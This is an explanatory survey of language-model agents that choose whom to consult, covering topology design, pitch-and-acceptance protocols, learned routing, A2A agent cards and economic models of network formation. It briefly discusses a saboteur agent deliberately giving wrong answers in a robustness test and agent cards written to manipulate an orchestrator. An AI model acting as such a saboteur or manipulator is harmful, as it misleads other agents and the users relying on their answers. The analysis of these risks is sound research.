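# Language-model agents that choose whom to consult: protocols, evidence and risks

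## Who decides which agents talk to each other

A large language model is a program that writes text, such as an answer, a plan or code, by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. A language-model agent is such a model with a prompt that gives it a role, and often with a memory and tools such as web search, so that it can act and send messages over several steps. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes an agent's type by its underlying model, the size of that model, and its system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to provide answers or to check them. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

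Developers often put several agents on one task. One agent plans, another writes code and a third tests it, or several agents answer the same question and then compare arguments. Every such system needs some rule for who reads whose messages. In most systems, a designer sets that rule in advance. In a smaller and newer group, the agents choose whom to consult as they work, and those choices determine the communication network.

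### Messages, links and weights

Agents of this sort influence one another through text. A model's context is the text in front of it when it writes, and it has a maximum length. When agent 1 sends a message to agent 2, the software copies agent 1's output into agent 2's context, and agent 2's next output depends on it as on everything else there. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, write the context of agent *i* after round *k* of the interaction as

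$$c^i(k) = \{\,c^i(0),\; x^i(k),\; x^j(k) \text{ for every } j \in N_i\,\}$$

Here c^i(0) is agent *i*'s starting prompt, x^i(k) is its latest response, and N_i is the set of agents whose responses it reads. Whoever chooses the agents in N_i therefore controls what evidence can reach agent *i*.

A group of agents forms a directed graph, a set of points (the agents) connected by arrows (the links). Each link runs from a source to a target, which receives the source's information, so agent 2 may read agent 1 without agent 1 reading agent 2. A link can also carry a weight that records how much information passes along it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy give each link several numbers, for the tokens exchanged (the word fragments that models read and write), the rounds of interaction and the reasoning effort.

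Krishnamurthy and colleagues illustrate split evidence with the question "Where is Alice's book?" One agent has a note that Alice put her book in the drawer; another knows only that Alice left the room. The first note is enough to answer the question. Add two more agents, and the case gets harder:

| Agent | Private evidence | Answer it would give alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice put her book in the drawer | In the drawer |
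| 2 | Alice left the room | Don't know |
| 3 | Bob then emptied the drawer into a box | Don't know |
| 4 | Bob's box is now in the attic | Don't know |

Suppose four agents must work out that a book is in the attic, and none can do it alone. Agent 4 reads one message from agent 1 and three from agent 3, puts the story together, and sends two messages to each of the others, so every agent now has the information to answer correctly. The network then has five links, with weights 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of ten. An agent's prominence is its share of the total link weight. Counting outgoing links, agent 4 has 60%, agent 3 has 30%, agent 1 has 10% and agent 2 has none.

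Suppose instead that the agents and evidence stay the same, but agents 2, 3 and 4 read only agent 1, which then holds all the outgoing weight. This choice is reasonable because only agent 1 has an answer to offer. Agents 2 and 4 repeat that the book is in the drawer, and agent 3 gets only as far as Bob's box. Agent 4 has the fact that would settle the matter, but no other agent reads agent 4.

### Links that a designer draws

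The simplest arrangement is for a person to choose the links. In *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the usual patterns: a chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next; a star, in which all messages go through one central agent; a tree; and a full graph, in which every agent reads every other agent's output. In their comparison, task performance varied by up to 10% depending on the pattern, and the best pattern differed between tasks.

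An experiment by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, helps explain why. They connected six agents running on GPT-3.5, an old and now weak model, and set them questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer and recorded how often the group's final answer flipped. On 500 questions that the group had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer. The fully connected group was the most easily swayed in both directions. Reducing its links to a chain cut their index of error spreading by up to 19%, while expanding a chain to a full graph raised the index for correct information by 10.5%. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density of links. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good network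 has dense links around accurate agents and sparse links around error-prone ones. Such a network is hard to build because somebody has to know beforehand which agents will be accurate on the question at hand.

A pattern that suits one question may also fail on the next. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a trip planner with separate agents for flights, visas and the itinerary. The flight agent finds a route with a stop in a third country. The visa agent has no link from the flight agent, so it applies the rules for a direct flight, and the finished itinerary omits a transit visa. Their remedy, SPLICE, runs the workflow once, adds a single link where evidence seems to be missing, reruns the agents downstream of it, and either keeps the new answer or returns to the old one. SPLICE raised scores on web tasks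 by 8.0% over the unaltered workflow. It needs the option to return to the old answer because a new link can lead the receiving agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Links that a central program generates

In SPLICE, a program outside the group picks the new link. In many methods from 2025 and 2026, such a program designs the entire network anew for each task. *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how these methods developed. Methods such as AgentPrune and G-Designer start from a dense template and cut or reweight its links, while ARG-Designer starts with an empty network and adds agents one at a time.

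GoAgent itself assembles the network from ready-made teams. A language model first proposes a pool of groups (16, for example), each with its roles and internal links. A debugging group might have a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator in a row. When a query arrives, a separate trained network picks a group, predicts which of the groups already in the graph should send to it, and repeats this until it picks a stop symbol. The probability of a graph G for a query Q is the product of all these steps:

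$$P(G \mid Q) = \prod_i P(M_i \mid G_{<i}, Q) \prod_{j<i} P(e_{ji} \mid M_i, G_{<i}, Q)$$

M_i is the group added at step *i*, G_{<i} is the graph built so far, and e_{ji} is a link from group *j* to group *i*. The agents start work only when the graph is complete. To train the generator, Chen and colleagues ran many candidate graphs on training questions and kept the smallest of those that produced the correct answer. They report an average accuracy of 93.84% on six benchmarks, with token use down by about 17%.

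*Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026) builds on ARG-Designer. *QueenBee* (2026) presents a method that writes an executable coordination program, which covers which agents are connected, when they communicate and how they process what they receive.

It is unclear how much these methods help. Shen and colleagues found that the graphs from AgentPrune and a similar method, AgentDropout, balanced the spread of errors against the spread of insights no better than random graphs of moderate density. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a tool that estimates how much each link contributes to the outcome. Applying the tool to several graph generators improved the trade-off between performance and communication overhead, which suggests that generated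 graphs contain links that contribute little.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts this literature by whether the structure is set before deployment, before a particular run, or during the run. Who sets the structure is a separate question, because a central program can rewire a group during a run without letting the agents choose whom they talk to.

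*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACTS, a borderline case of agents choosing whom to consult. Each agent has a learned policy that uses local information to select a mode every round, such as broadcasting, receiving or working alone. In the selective modes, the policy also scores the other agents and links to those with above-average scores. Li and colleagues class this as a decentralized topology. With GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS averaged 75.0% over nine benchmarks, against 62.8% for the best of four central generators and 65.0% for the best hand-designed system. But each group had only three agents, and small separate networks selected the partners, not the language models themselves. Li and colleagues trained these networks jointly on a single team reward, the task score minus a penalty for tokens, while the language models stayed frozen.

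### Links that the agents choose

In an endogenous network, links result from the agents' own choices. The language model reads what the candidates have written, and its output determines whom it consults or how much weight a link gets. Protocols differ in who approaches whom. In some, an agent sends a pitch, a message arguing that another agent should connect to it. Agents seldom choose from the whole population. Their exposure, meaning the candidates they see, usually depends on the surrounding software. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's system, an administrator program draws the pairs that meet.

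GoAgent also produces a new network for every query, but a central generator chooses the links. The generator learns from questions with known answers, and its training data excludes graphs that fail on them. Agents that choose partners in the middle of a task usually have no answer key. They rely on the messages in their context, which the candidates wrote. A candidate can therefore win links by writing persuasively, which is impossible when the links are set before any agent writes. The agents' choices also affect later choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe how the network shapes the agents' contexts, the contexts shape their responses, and the responses change the network.

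One reason to let agents choose whom to consult is that no single agent can see everything. Krishnamurthy and colleagues name privacy requirements, finite context windows and computing costs as limits on what each agent can read. Connecting every agent to every other doesn't solve this in a large group, because 100 agents would need 9,900 links, each adding text to some agent's context. A sparse network adds less text, but the right choice of links depends on where the evidence is, and in the visa example nobody knew that until the flight agent had found its route.

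Searching centrally for the best network also takes a lot of computation. Among *n* agents there are n(n−1) possible links, each present or absent, so four agents allow 4,096 patterns and ten allow about 10^27. Yang and colleagues point out that judging any one pattern takes a complete run of the system. An agent that picks from a few candidates avoids that search but gives up any guarantee of finding a good overall pattern. Central planning also can't include partners that nobody anticipated. GoAgent's generator, for example, can pick only from its pool. Yang and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face offer thousands of models and that agents may join or leave a system while it runs.

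When agents choose whom to consult, nobody reviews the resulting network in advance. A designer can look at a fixed chain before it runs and ask what happens if the second agent is wrong, but a network that forms during the run may take a different shape the next time. This matters most if a few agents end up with most of the links. Mark Newman's 2003 review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, describes simulations on maps of the Internet and the Web. Deleting points at random hardly lengthened the paths between the rest, but deleting the best-connected few percent destroyed nearly all communication. A well-connected agent that gives wrong answers may do more harm than one that drops out, because its errors go to every agent linked to it.

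### Patterns that choice produces

Network science has found regularities that tend to appear when the members of a network choose their own ties. The best known is preferential attachment, in which members with many links tend to gain new ones faster. Barabási and Albert showed in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999) that a growing network in which newcomers favour well-connected points ends up with a few very large hubs. Preferential attachment would occur in the search for Alice's book if a fifth agent joined and linked to agent 1 because it saw that three others read agent 1.

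Homophily is the tendency to link to others like oneself. For example, an agent may prefer to consult agents that run on the same model as it does. Newman's review illustrates homophily with 1,958 couples in San Francisco, classified by each partner's race. The couples scored 0.621 on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that everyone has a partner from their own group.

Triadic closure is the tendency to link to the contacts of one's contacts. If agent 2 reads agent 4 and agent 4 reads agent 3, agent 2 tends to start reading agent 3 as well. Reciprocity is the tendency of links to run both ways, so agent 3 is more likely to start reading agent 4 once agent 4 has read agent 3. Centrality is a general term for measures of how important a position in the network is, and prominence is a simple one. In the version of the example where the group finds the book, agent 4 is the most central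 agent because it brings the evidence together and passes on the answer.

*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) compares the choices language models make with preferential attachment (linking to those who already have many links), triadic closure (linking to a contact's contacts) and homophily (linking to those who are similar). None of these is a tendency to pick whoever is right. An agent's popularity can be good evidence that it is right if earlier agents checked what it said before linking to it, but it is very weak evidence if they copied one another.

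Zhang and Krishnamurthy call a network capability-aligned when the stronger agents become central. They call it capability-misaligned when weaker or equally strong agents become central, or when the stronger ones stay at the edge. By "stronger" they mean a newer or larger model, which is a workable proxy in an experiment but not the only thing that matters. In the example of Alice's book, agent 4's information about the attic matters more than the size of its model, and a larger model in agent 1's place would still have had information only about the drawer. An agent can therefore deserve attention for its general ability or for holding the evidence a particular question needs, and a network can direct attention to agents with one and overlook agents with the other. For any system in which agents choose whom to consult, we need to know whether attention goes to the agents that deserve it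 and how the group's answers change when it does not.

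## Protocols in which agents choose whom to consult

When an agent picks a partner, it makes one decision in a longer chain, and other parties often make the rest. In the search for Alice's book, agent 3 needs agent 4's note about the attic. It can consult agent 4 only if the software shows it agent 4 as a candidate, and it has a reason to do so only if it learns something about agent 4's note. Every protocol for choosing partners has to settle five matters:

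1. Exposure: which candidates does an agent see?
2. Information: what does it learn about them before it chooses?
3. Proposal: who makes the first move?
4. Acceptance: can the other side refuse, and who sets the weight of the link?
5. Feedback: how do past dealings change later choices?

Existing protocols fall into roughly five families, which leave these decisions to different parties.

| Family | Exposure | Information | Proposal | Acceptance and weight | Feedback |
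|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | Software draws up the list | Software selects the facts | The choosing agent | Nobody; the choice makes the link | Only what the list shows |
| Pitch and acceptance | A program draws the pairs | The candidate writes a pitch; the program adds facts | The candidate, when the program prompts it | The agent that receives the pitch | The program draws prominent types more often |
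| Learned choice | Usually the whole team | Developers select the inputs | Each agent's trained policy or router | Usually nobody | Training, or a running record of success |
| Published descriptions | A registry, or whoever supplies the addresses | The candidate's owner writes a description | The agent that needs help | The candidate may reject the task | Each user keeps its own records, if any |
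| Free messaging | The shared environment and each agent's memory | Whatever agents have written to one another | Any agent | The recipient, by replying or not | Each agent's memory |

Agents make most of these decisions only in free messaging. In the other protocol families, a designer, a program or a registry strongly influences which agents can become prominent, whatever the agents prefer.

### Choice from a list

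In the simplest protocol, software lists candidates in an agent's context, with a few facts about each, and asks the agent to name one or more. The link exists as soon as the agent answers. Papachristou and Yuan's experiments on how models pick contacts use a protocol of this kind.

The information on the list limits which tendencies can appear. An agent can favour popular candidates only if it sees how many links they have, and it can favour candidates that run on the same model as itself only if it sees which model each one uses. For example, if agent 3's list shows only that agent 1 has three readers and that agents 2 and 4 have none, agent 1 looks like the sensible choice. If the list also shows the subject of each agent's note, and agent 4's is the most relevant, agent 4 looks like the better choice.

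This family of protocols is the easiest to experiment on because researchers can change one fact at a time and see how the agents' choices change. In a working system, someone has to write the list of agents and keep it accurate, and a list of a thousand agents won't fit comfortably into a model's context.

### Pitch and acceptance

Zhang and Krishnamurthy let the candidates argue for themselves. Their network starts with four unconnected agents, two of type R and two of type B. In one experiment, for example, the R agents are Explainers and the B agents are Verifiers. At each step, an administrator program draws one of three events:

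- With a probability of 25%, a new agent joins and pitches to existing agents.
- With a probability of 25%, a new agent joins and existing agents pitch to it.
- With a probability of 50%, nobody joins, and existing agents pitch to other existing agents.

Each event consists of three pitches, and a new agent is equally likely to be of either type. A standard run of 100 steps therefore has 300 pitches and adds about 50 agents to the original four.

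The program also selects which agents meet. It first draws a type for the source. The probability of drawing type R is the total outgoing weight of all R agents plus 1.5 for each R agent, divided by the same sum for the whole network. It draws the target's type the same way, using incoming weight. In each case, it then picks an agent of that type uniformly at random. A frequently consulted Explainer is therefore no more likely to be picked than an ignored one, and a link gained by either raises every Explainer's chance of being picked equally.

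Once the program has a pair, it gives the source both agents' roles and model names and the source's own piece of evidence, and prompts it to write one paragraph persuading the target to collaborate. The target then receives the pitch, the source's role, model and evidence, and a request for budgets of tokens, additional rounds of communication, and reasoning effort. The target can refuse, or it can accept and grant up to the requested amount of each. The maximums are 100 tokens (perhaps 75 words), three rounds and an effort level of three.

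Finally, the program normalises the grants within each event. It divides each token grant by the event's token total, and does the same for rounds and effort. Each step therefore adds one unit of weight in each dimension.

Here is one event with invented numbers. Ten steps have passed, so the network holds 30 units of weight. It has five Explainers and five Verifiers, and the Explainers hold 21 of the 30 outgoing units, a prominence of 70%. A newcomer arrives, and existing agents pitch to it. The chance that any one of these sources is an Explainer is (21 + 5 × 1.5) / (30 + 10 × 1.5), or 63%. Suppose the program draws two Explainers and a Verifier, and the newcomer replies as follows:

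| Source | Tokens | Rounds | Effort | Weight added after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 80 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.30 |
| Explainer B | refused | refused | refused | 0 |
| Verifier | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

The Explainers now hold 23.3 of 33 units, or 70.6%. Only the proportions of the grants matter, so grants of 8 and 2 tokens would have added the same token weight as 80 and 20. When a newcomer pitches, it is the only source in the event, so it collects the full outgoing weight as long as one target accepts, even if that target grants few tokens. Sources compete for weight only in the other two kinds of event.

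Two of these rules affect how the results can be interpreted. One is that the program draws candidates in proportion to the prominence of their type, with a small allowance for the number of agents of that type. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this as realistic, since agents with finite budgets can't look at everyone. But it builds preferential attachment into exposure. Even if every target treated every source alike, the type with more outgoing weight would pitch more often. The rule cannot explain which type gets ahead, because both start with two agents, no links and even odds. If Explainers lead in run after run, the cause must be how the agents write and answer pitches, though the sampling may then widen the gap.

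The other rule is the criterion for acceptance. Zhang and Krishnamurthy instruct the target to favour the agent it judges more reliable, "considering the persuasiveness, representativeness, and confidence of its pitch". This criterion favours an Explainer that states its answer flatly over a Verifier that lists what it could not confirm, even if the Verifier is right more often. If targets favour confident agents, they do so partly because they were instructed to. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call the agents' evaluations autonomous, which fits the amounts the agents grant better than the standard they apply, since the instructions supply that standard.

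The target can partly check a pitch because it sees the source's evidence. But the published prompt has no place for the target's own evidence, which would help it work out what it is missing. The prompt also names the source's model, so a target might prefer a larger model for its name alone.

### Choices that agents learn

In the protocols above, a language model picks a partner by reading text. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, hand the choice to a small separate network. They train it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Their teams have two specialists and a reviewer, and a further agent writes the final answer. In every round, each of the three takes one of six actions:

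- work alone;
- send its output to all the others;
- send a query to one other agent;
- collect the output of all the others;
- pass its output to the next agent for checking;
- exchange messages with one partner.

The three actions together make up the network for that round.

The difficulty in training is that the team earns a single reward, and nobody knows which agent's action deserves the credit. Jiang and colleagues use an existing technique, QMIX. For each agent *i*, the network estimates a value Q_i for every action it could take. During training, a second network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate Q_tot for the team, under one constraint:

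$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

In words, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. The best combination of actions is therefore the one in which every agent takes its own best action. With three agents and six actions there are 216 combinations, but each agent needs to compare only six numbers. After training, the combining network is no longer necessary, and the agents choose separately. The reward itself is

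$$R = w_{acc} \cdot \text{accuracy} - w_{tok} \cdot \min\left(\frac{\text{tokens used}}{10{,}000},\, 1\right)$$

For one of the models, accuracy has a weight of 1.25 and tokens have a weight of 0.10, so a correct answer that used 5,000 tokens scores 1.20 and a wrong answer scores zero or less.

Before each action, the network passes the agents' observations along the current links, up to two steps. In a team of three, an agent's choice can therefore depend on data from both of the others, which makes it less local than the phrase "decentralised execution" suggests. The agent picks a pattern of connection rather than reading and weighing rival offers. Jiang and colleagues do not specify how it picks the one partner for a query. The other agents cannot veto a broadcast.

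Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.73% on seven benchmarks in coding, reasoning and mathematics, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the underlying model. AutoGen, a software framework for building agent teams, averaged 68.60%, and the best central generator averaged 60.37%. The only fixed network in the comparison, a debate in which all agents read one another, averaged 55.46%, and the model on its own averaged 48.73%. With Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Agent Q-Mix averaged 66.90% and the debate averaged 54.03%.

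The choice of links probably does not explain the whole gap. The gains were largest in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, Agent Q-Mix scored 63.33% and the debate 30.00%. But Jiang and colleagues report that in mathematics the trained agents mostly chose to broadcast to everyone. If all of them do so, the network is fully connected, which a designer could have specified by hand and which the debate already had. The two systems also differ in their roles, prompts and method of reaching a final answer. A cleaner test would keep those the same and compare chosen links with fixed ones.

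The evidence that letting agents choose whom to consult saves tokens is better. On easy coding tasks, the agents learned to work alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens, while the other multi-agent systems used between 471,000 and 2.71 million.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues bears directly on whether unreliable agents keep their influence. They replaced one of three agents with a saboteur that deliberately gave wrong answers. On 70 questions from MMLU-Pro, Agent Q-Mix lost 2.86 points (two questions) and the debate lost 8.57 (six questions). The saboteur ended up with far fewer outgoing links, and the other two agents talked to each other more. This is encouraging, but some of the saboteur's outgoing links depend on its own action, which the trained network presumably still selected. An attacker that controlled its own messages would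 have no reason to send fewer of them.

In ACTS, the system of Li and colleagues, an agent can refuse by deciding to work alone, which removes it from the other agents' lists of possible partners for the next round. When all three agents in a group take part, each has two candidates, so the rule of linking to above-average candidates picks the better one.

### Agents that pass tasks along

The agents in *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also learn while they work. Each has a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which carries it out, both run by a language model. When a task arrives, the system estimates the skills it requires as a list of numbers and gives it to the agent whose list of capabilities is the closest match. That agent's router then chooses whether the agent should do the whole task, forward it unchanged, or split it, do the part that suits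 it and pass on the rest.

After each task, the system updates the weight of the link between every two agents that dealt with each other:

$$w_{new} = \alpha\, w_{old} + (1-\alpha)\, S$$

S measures how well the handover went, and α sets how slowly old experience fades. Suppose α is 0.8, a link's weight starts at 0.5, and S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success would raise the weight to 0.6. Three failures in a row would instead lower it from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.32 and then 0.256. The system deletes links whose weight falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.3 it would delete this link after the third failure.

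In the published algorithm, the link weights play no part in selecting the next agent, although updating them looks like a direct way to move attention towards agents that perform well. The formula ranks all the other agents by how closely their capabilities match the task. Past success affects the choice through the capability lists, which the system updates in a similar way, and through the router's memory of earlier cases. The ranking also requires an up-to-date list of every agent's capabilities, which is hard to maintain without some central directory.

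The tests covered small teams. With three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, AgentNet solved 86% of 100 puzzles from BBH, a set of reasoning problems. GPTSwarm, which tunes its connections with an optimiser, also scored 86%, while MetaGPT, a fixed pipeline modelled on the roles in a software company, scored 53%. Without the earlier phase of learning from practice tasks, AgentNet scored 76%.

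Yang, Chai and colleagues tested the effect of replacing parts of the router with random picks. Choosing the next agent at random hurt performance less than randomising the decision to forward, split or execute. In such a small team, whether an agent delegates apparently matters more than which agent it chooses. Selection should matter more when agents differ, and there is weak evidence of this. With five agents, teams with varied skills scored 86% and identical agents 79%. With three agents, however, the identical team was slightly ahead, at 86% to 84%. On 100 puzzles, differences of this size could be due to chance.

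*Proxifield* (2026) continues this line of work. It connects agents by semantic proximity (closeness of meaning), without a central generator or access to private training records. The tests compare central and decentralised protocols as the number of agents grows and as agents fail, conditions in which decentralised systems should have an advantage.

### Discovery through published descriptions

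A developer who runs all the agents can give each one a score or a capability list, but this is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open standard for this case. Ghumare (2026) reports in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations support the standard and that version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Under A2A, an agent that wants to delegate work cannot see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plans, whereas a target in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's protocol sees the source's model and evidence.

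Each agent has an agent card, a machine-readable file that its owner uses to advertise it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in version 1.0. Eight are required: the agent's name, description, version number, addresses where other agents can reach it, technical capabilities, default input and output formats, and skills. The six optional fields cover the provider, two kinds of security information, digital signatures, and links to documentation and an icon.

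The skills field matters most when an agent chooses whom to consult. Each skill has a name, a free-text description, optional tags and sample requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents the fields, describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept" for behaviour at which the agent is likely to succeed. Ghumare tells developers that the sample requests are closer to advertising copy than to documentation. The card is in effect an advertisement that the agent's owner writes once for all possible readers.

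Suppose that the trip planner from the earlier example needs an outside agent for visa rules. An orchestrator, the agent that splits up the job and picks others for the parts, would proceed roughly like this:

1. It receives the task from the user, along with the addresses of one or more providers.
2. It requests each provider's card, which usually sits at a fixed location on the provider's website.
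3. Software copies the card's free text into the orchestrator's context.
4. The orchestrator's language model compares the descriptions with the task and selects an agent, or none.
5. The orchestrator sends the task. The chosen agent may complete it, ask for more information, fail or reject it.

No person needs to look at a card at any point. The provider decides whether to accept a task, as the fifth step shows, but accepting it does not create a lasting link. For the next visa question, the orchestrator can start again from the cards.

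The A2A standard largely leaves open which agents a client gets to see. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to find an agent's card. A client that knows the agent's domain can look in the fixed location, a developer can enter the details by hand, or the client can search a registry, a catalogue of cards. A2A defines no common interface for registries, so each operator decides how to search and rank them. Google's Agent Registry, for example, bases its keyword search on the skills field, as Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* explains. A search for "transit visa" might therefore miss a good visa agent whose owner wrote only "entry requirements" in that field. A draft specification, IETF's *agent-uri* (2026), proposes a shared scheme for addressing and finding agents. Protocols such as A2A could run on top of it.

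Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that A2A gives no guidance on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond checking that it has the right format. An optional signature can prove who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but an owner can still sign false claims, and a dishonest owner can write a card to manipulate the orchestrator. None of the card's 14 fields records how earlier tasks went, so an orchestrator can learn from them only if it keeps its own records or relies on a registry that does.

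Agora, another standard for agent communication, lets agents negotiate the format of their messages but not who receives them (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024, *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*).

### Free messaging with memory

In the last family, agents form links by messaging each other, without a separate step for proposing a link. They share an environment, such as a simulated town or a message board, and write to whomever they like among those they meet or remember. A recipient accepts by replying and refuses by staying silent. Researchers reconstruct the network from the message log. They have to decide how many messages, over what period, count as a link, and the same log can yield a dense or a sparse network depending on that choice.

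Memory limits whom an agent can consult, much as the administrator's sampling does in the pitch protocol, because an agent cannot write to a distant partner it has forgotten. The rules for what an agent stores therefore help determine which links form. In AgentNet, for example, each agent's memory has a fixed capacity. When it is full, the agent discards the record that seems least useful, based on how often it has used the record, how recent the record is and how unusual it is. An agent that managed its contacts this way would tend to keep the partners it consults often and lose the others, which would be preferential attachment even without a list of who is popular.

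AgentNet's agents can store records of tasks that went well because the practice tasks have known answers. In free conversation, if agent 1 wrongly tells another agent that the book is in the drawer, that agent can learn of the error only if somebody opens the drawer. Otherwise, it remembers only that agent 1 replied promptly and sounded sure.

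## What economic theory says about choosing whom to listen to

An agent that consults another uses tokens and time, and benefits only if the information is worth more than that. People who ask colleagues for advice face the same trade-off, which economists have modelled since the 1990s. Economists use these models to study which networks form when each member acts in its own interest, and how well a group judges once such a network is in place. The models don't include language, so they can't explain what makes a pitch persuasive.

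### Stable networks and efficient networks

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, introduced the connections model. Each member benefits from everyone it can reach, directly or through others, but less from those further away, and it pays for every link it maintains. In the simplest version, member *i* receives

$$u_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \delta^{\,t_{ij}} - c\, d_i$$

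Here t_ij is the number of links on the shortest path between *i* and *j*, δ is a number between 0 and 1, c is the cost of a link, and d_i is the number of links that *i* has. A member that *i* cannot reach adds nothing. Information flows both ways along a link, and the two members it connects each bear the full cost c.

A link forms only if both sides agree, but either side can cut it. A network is pairwise stable if no member would gain by cutting one of its links and no unlinked pair could add a link that benefits one of them without hurting the other. It is efficient if no other network has a higher total payoff.

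Take five agents, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. A direct contact is worth 0.5 and a contact's contact is worth 0.25. If four agents link to a fifth and to nobody else, they form a star:

| Position | Benefit | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Each leaf | 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The star's total payoff is 2.2, the highest possible for any network of these five agents. But the centre gains 0.1 from every link it cuts, because each link to a leaf has a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.6. In a circle, every agent would have two links and get 0.3, but an agent that cut one of them would get 0.34. At these values, the only stable network has no links, so every agent gets 0.

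The conflict depends on the cost of a link. For five agents and δ = 0.5, Jackson and Wolinsky's results give these ranges:

| Cost of a link | Efficient network | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Everyone linked to everyone | Yes, and no other network is |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Yes, but other networks can be too |
| 0.5 to 0.875 | Star | No |
| Above 0.875 | No links | Yes |

The leaves could solve this by paying the centre. In the example, a little over 0.1 per link would be enough. But once members can bargain, the centre may charge more than that, and the leaves may then link to one another to avoid paying. In Jackson and Wolinsky's three-member case, with δ = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.3, the efficient network is a line. With equal bargaining power, the middle member gets 0.57 and the outer two get 0.37 each. If the outer two link to each other, everyone gets 0.40, so they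 add the link even though the total falls from 1.30 to 1.20.

The conflict between stable and efficient networks is general. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no rule for dividing the proceeds can always make an efficient network stable if it treats members alike and keeps each connected group's proceeds within that group. Dividing the total equally among the whole population, connected or not, does make an efficient network stable, because a member then gains only when the total rises. ACTS and Agent Q-Mix train their agents on a single team reward, which has much the same effect. The conflict is therefore a more serious concern for agents with different owners, such as those that find each other through agent cards, than for a team with one developer.

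### Stars and information gatherers

Whether a network is stable can depend on who pays for each link. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000), an agent can link to anyone without asking, and whoever initiates the link bears the whole cost. Suppose that the four leaves in the example pay for their links to the centre, and information still flows both ways. Each leaf gets 0.65 as before, while the centre gets 2.0 and pays nothing. No agent can do better by changing its own links, so the star, which was unstable under shared costs, is now stable. In *Core and periphery in networks*, a star of this kind is the only equilibrium when extra connections bring diminishing returns and information loses value with distance. Its centre maintains no links and earns more than any other agent.

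A hub does not always form. If information flows only to the member who forms the link, and none is lost on the way, Bala and Goyal's process leads to a wheel, in which each member consults exactly one other, information travels all the way round, and no member is more prominent than the rest. Information also flows one way when agents pick sources from a list, but a message that five language models have paraphrased in turn has probably lost some detail, which makes short paths through a hub more attractive.

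These models take it for granted that every member has something to tell. Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, let members decide how much information to gather for themselves. Member *i* gathers an amount x_i at a cost of c per unit, pays k for each of the η_i links it initiates, and receives

$$\Pi_i = f\Big(x_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j\Big) - c\,x_i - k\,\eta_i$$

N_i is the set of members directly linked to *i*, and f has diminishing returns, so each further unit of information is worth less than the one before. A member on its own would stop gathering at ŷ, the amount at which one more unit is worth exactly what it costs.

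If a link costs less than gathering ŷ alone, every strict equilibrium (one in which any member who changed course would lose by it) has much the same structure. A few hubs gather information, everyone else links to all of them, and the group gathers ŷ in total. One member's information is as good as another's, so if agent A gains by linking to agent B, everyone else does too. All the gatherers are therefore connected to one another and share the same total, and none has a reason to continue once that total reaches ŷ.

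If f(y) = ln(1 + y), c = 0.5 and k = 0.3, then ŷ = 1. One hub gathers one unit and nets 0.19. Every other member links to the hub, gathers nothing and nets 0.39. A group of 800 gathers no more than a group of eight. The total payoff would be highest at 2n − 1 units for n members, or 15 units for a group of eight, but the hub stops at one because it ignores the benefit to its readers.

All the members in this model start out identical, so which one becomes the hub is arbitrary. Galeotti and Goyal show that a tiny cost advantage is enough to decide it. Attention in the resulting network does go to the best-informed member, but that member is well informed because the others have stopped looking for information themselves, and it may be no more able than they are. *Acquiring Information through Peers* (Herskovic and Ramos, 2020) also starts with identical members, who want to match what others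 do as well as be accurate, and they too end up in a hierarchy.

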